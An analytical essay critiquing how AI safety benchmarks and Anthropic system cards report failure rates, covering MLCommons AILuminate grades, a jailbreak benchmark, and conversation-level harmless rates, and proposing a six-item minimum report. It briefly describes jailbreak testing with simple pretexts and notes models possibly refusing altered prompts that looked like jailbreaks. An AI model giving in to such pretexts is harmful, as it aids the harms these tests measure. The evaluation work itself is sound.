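| Excellent | Failure rate of 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | Ratio of 0.5 or less |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | Ratio from 1.5 to below 3 |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more |

MLCommons bases its reference on the two best-scoring systems with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. It uses the higher of their two failure rates, both overall and for each hazard.

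The overall grade pools all the responses, so it can hide a concentrated failure. Suppose each of twelve hazards has 1,000 prompts, and the reference fails on 2% of the prompts for each hazard. A system that fails on 2 prompts for each of eleven hazards and on 90 for the twelfth has an overall failure rate of 112 in 12,000, or 0.93%. That is 0.47 times the reference's rate, which earns an overall grade of Very Good. On the twelfth hazard, the system fails at 4.5 times the reference's rate, which is graded Poor.

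Anyone who looks at the hazard grades will see the problem, but MLCommons lets companies publicize the top-level grade if they name the language, benchmark, version, system and date of retrieval. It could also require them to state the lowest hazard grade, which would add only a few words.

The hazard grade Poor has no upper bound, so if the reference fails on 2% of prompts, a system that fails on 6% gets the same grade as one that fails on 60%. Each hazard grade also combines prompts from users who ask directly with prompts from users who try a simple pretext, such as claiming to be an AI safety researcher. A system that fails only on the pretexts could therefore look moderately weak on both kinds of prompt. *AILuminate* lists separate grades for such subgroups as a possible improvement. Outsiders can't calculate these grades, because MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret to stop developers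 from training on them.

Because the grades are relative, they adjust for how hard each hazard is. If the reference fails on 20% of the prompts for one hazard, a system that fails on 25% is graded Good for that hazard. This makes the grades better than raw rates for finding a weakness peculiar to one system, but worse for estimating harm. The grades also depend on which systems serve as the reference, since other systems will get better grades on any hazard that the reference systems handle badly.

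The judges add further uncertainty. MLCommons designed them to miss as few failures as possible, so they wrongly label many safe responses unsafe. *AILuminate* warns that a result's error band can span several grades. The same bias affects the reference, so much of the error cancels in the ratio. But it won't cancel if the judges mislabel one system's safe answers unusually often on a particular hazard.

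In a newer test from the same organization, the average describes few of the systems tested. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open systems with ordinary prompts and then with jailbreak versions of the same prompts. The average failure rate rose by 7.57 points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. The increase averaged about 21 points for the three smaller systems, so the change for the other five must have averaged about zero. Three of those five failed less often on the jailbreak prompts than on the ordinary ones.

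Those three may be more robust, but Maple and colleagues also consider that the systems may have failed to understand the altered prompts, or refused them because they looked like jailbreaks. The benchmark used only 24 original prompts per hazard, so before any attack, each prompt accounts for about 4 percentage points in a system's failure rate for that hazard.

### What Anthropic's system cards show

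Developers publish their own test results in system cards, documents released with a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, gives overall results for single-message tests covering 16 policy areas and seven languages. It reports a "harmless response rate", the share of harmful prompts for which the response didn't facilitate the requested harm. Child safety and self-harm also have their own tables, which include longer conversations with a simulated user.

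| Share of responses or conversations (%) | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 areas, single message | 94.67 (± 0.73) | 99.53 (± 0.08) |
| Child safety, single message | 99.90 (± 0.15) | 99.98 (± 0.05) |
| Child safety, conversation | 84 (± 6) | 100 |
| Self-harm, single message | 99.30 (± 0.34) | 100 |
| Self-harm, conversation | 60 (± 14) | 94 (± 7) |

Other companies' software uses the model through the API, while claude.ai is Anthropic's own product and has its own system prompt. A company that uses the API without a system prompt can't rely on the 94% figure, which is a good reason to test each configuration separately. All these figures were measured without the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in normal operation.

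Anthropic scored single messages and conversations differently, so the fall from 99.30% to 60% doesn't measure the effect of conversation length. For single messages, it counted responses that didn't help with the harm. For conversations, it counted those in which the model behaved appropriately from start to finish. Each area also has its own grading rules for conversations, so Anthropic advises against comparing areas.

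The other four Claude models in the same table scored between 54% and 69%, so Fable 5.1's 60% isn't evidence of a weakness peculiar to that model either. These conversations seem to be hard for all recent Claude models. The table doesn't include other companies' models, so readers can't tell from it whether the problem is specific to Claude.

The margin of 14 points is about what 50 independent conversations would give. The true uncertainty is larger if those conversations came from only a few scenarios. A new test of influence operations, for example, drew ten conversations from each of 16 scenarios.

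The overall rate of 94.67% is consistent with a much wider range of results in individual areas. If all 16 areas have equal weight and the separate tables for child safety and self-harm use the same prompts, the other 14 areas have an average failure rate of about 6.0%. That could mean 6% in each of them, or 84% in one and no failures in the other 13.

Anthropic's commentary narrows this range. Fable 5.1 scored 1.67 points below Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic attributes most of that gap to requests about illegal substances. If all areas are weighted equally, Fable 5.1's harmless rate in this area must be at least 13 points lower than Opus 5's. Anthropic adds that its grading was deliberately strict, and that many flagged responses discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. It does not give the failure rate for this area, where readers need it most.

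The single-message tables also pool the seven languages, so they can't show whether the model is weaker in one of them. For conversations outside child safety and self-harm, bar charts show the results by area. Anthropic names three areas where Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessor, Mythos 5: tracking and surveillance, biological weapons, and violent extremism.

The cards for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also summarize results in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of July 24 describes Opus 5's conversations as in line with those of an earlier model, except that some answers were longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of September 22 is more specific, reporting that Opus 5.5 improved on biological weapons but declined on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. Naming these declines in the opening summary is good practice, since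 many readers will stop there.

Anthropic also changes its categories. According to *Section 8*, an outside summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic added illegal substances as a category, separated self-harm from disordered eating, and merged two categories on child abuse. Illegal substances later accounted for most of Fable 5.1's shortfall. A strict limit on the worst category would have penalized Anthropic for adding the illegal substances category, even though the addition made its tests more informative.

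Regrouping also makes cards hard to compare over time. Anthropic deals with this by giving updated results for older models in each new card, which keeps comparisons within a card fair. It means that readers shouldn't combine figures from different cards. (Fable 5.1 is no longer the newest model in its line, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor on November 9.)

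Comparisons between companies are harder still. Ulurmak and Kurban found no set of tests that cover several aspects of safety and that developers have applied consistently to the leading models. Companies differ in their attacks, the number of attempts they allow, their judges and how they report results, so a difference between their published rates may come from any of these choices as well as from the models.

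### A minimum report

Most of the missing information would fit in a small data file. Six items would let readers look for concentrated failures themselves.

1. The number of prompts of each type and the weight of each type in every average. Without the weights, a reader can't tell whether a new average reflects a change in the model or in the test, and a company can't recalculate it for its own users.

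2. The number of different prompts in each cell and the number of runs of each. Fifty responses might come from fifty prompts or from five prompts run ten times, which is much weaker evidence about the type.

3. The full table, with the number of failures and responses in every cell. Separate averages by model, harm, language and number of turns show only main effects. The obvious objection is that a full table tells attackers where to aim. Failure rates don't require publishing the prompts, though, and a developer could hold back the most dangerous cells until it has fixed them. Maple and colleagues keep their attack prompts private but allow controlled access for auditors and trusted researchers, and the same arrangement could cover sensitive cells.

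4. An interval for every cell and for every difference between models that supports a conclusion. A cell with 20 prompts and a cell with 2,000 can show the same failure rate while justifying very different decisions. Intervals are far from standard practice. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

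5. The judge's version and instructions, with its rates of missed failures and false alarms. These rates should cover the worst cells as well as the whole test, since a release may depend on a single cell.

6. The comparisons and limits that the testers chose before seeing the results, and the number of cells they examined afterward. Sixteen areas in seven languages make 112 cells, and the worst of them will look bad partly by luck. A company that sets its limit after the test can also put it just above its own worst result. A similar complaint already exists about tests of dangerous capabilities. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that its newest model falls short of the next threshold for biological risk, but objects that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have crossed it.
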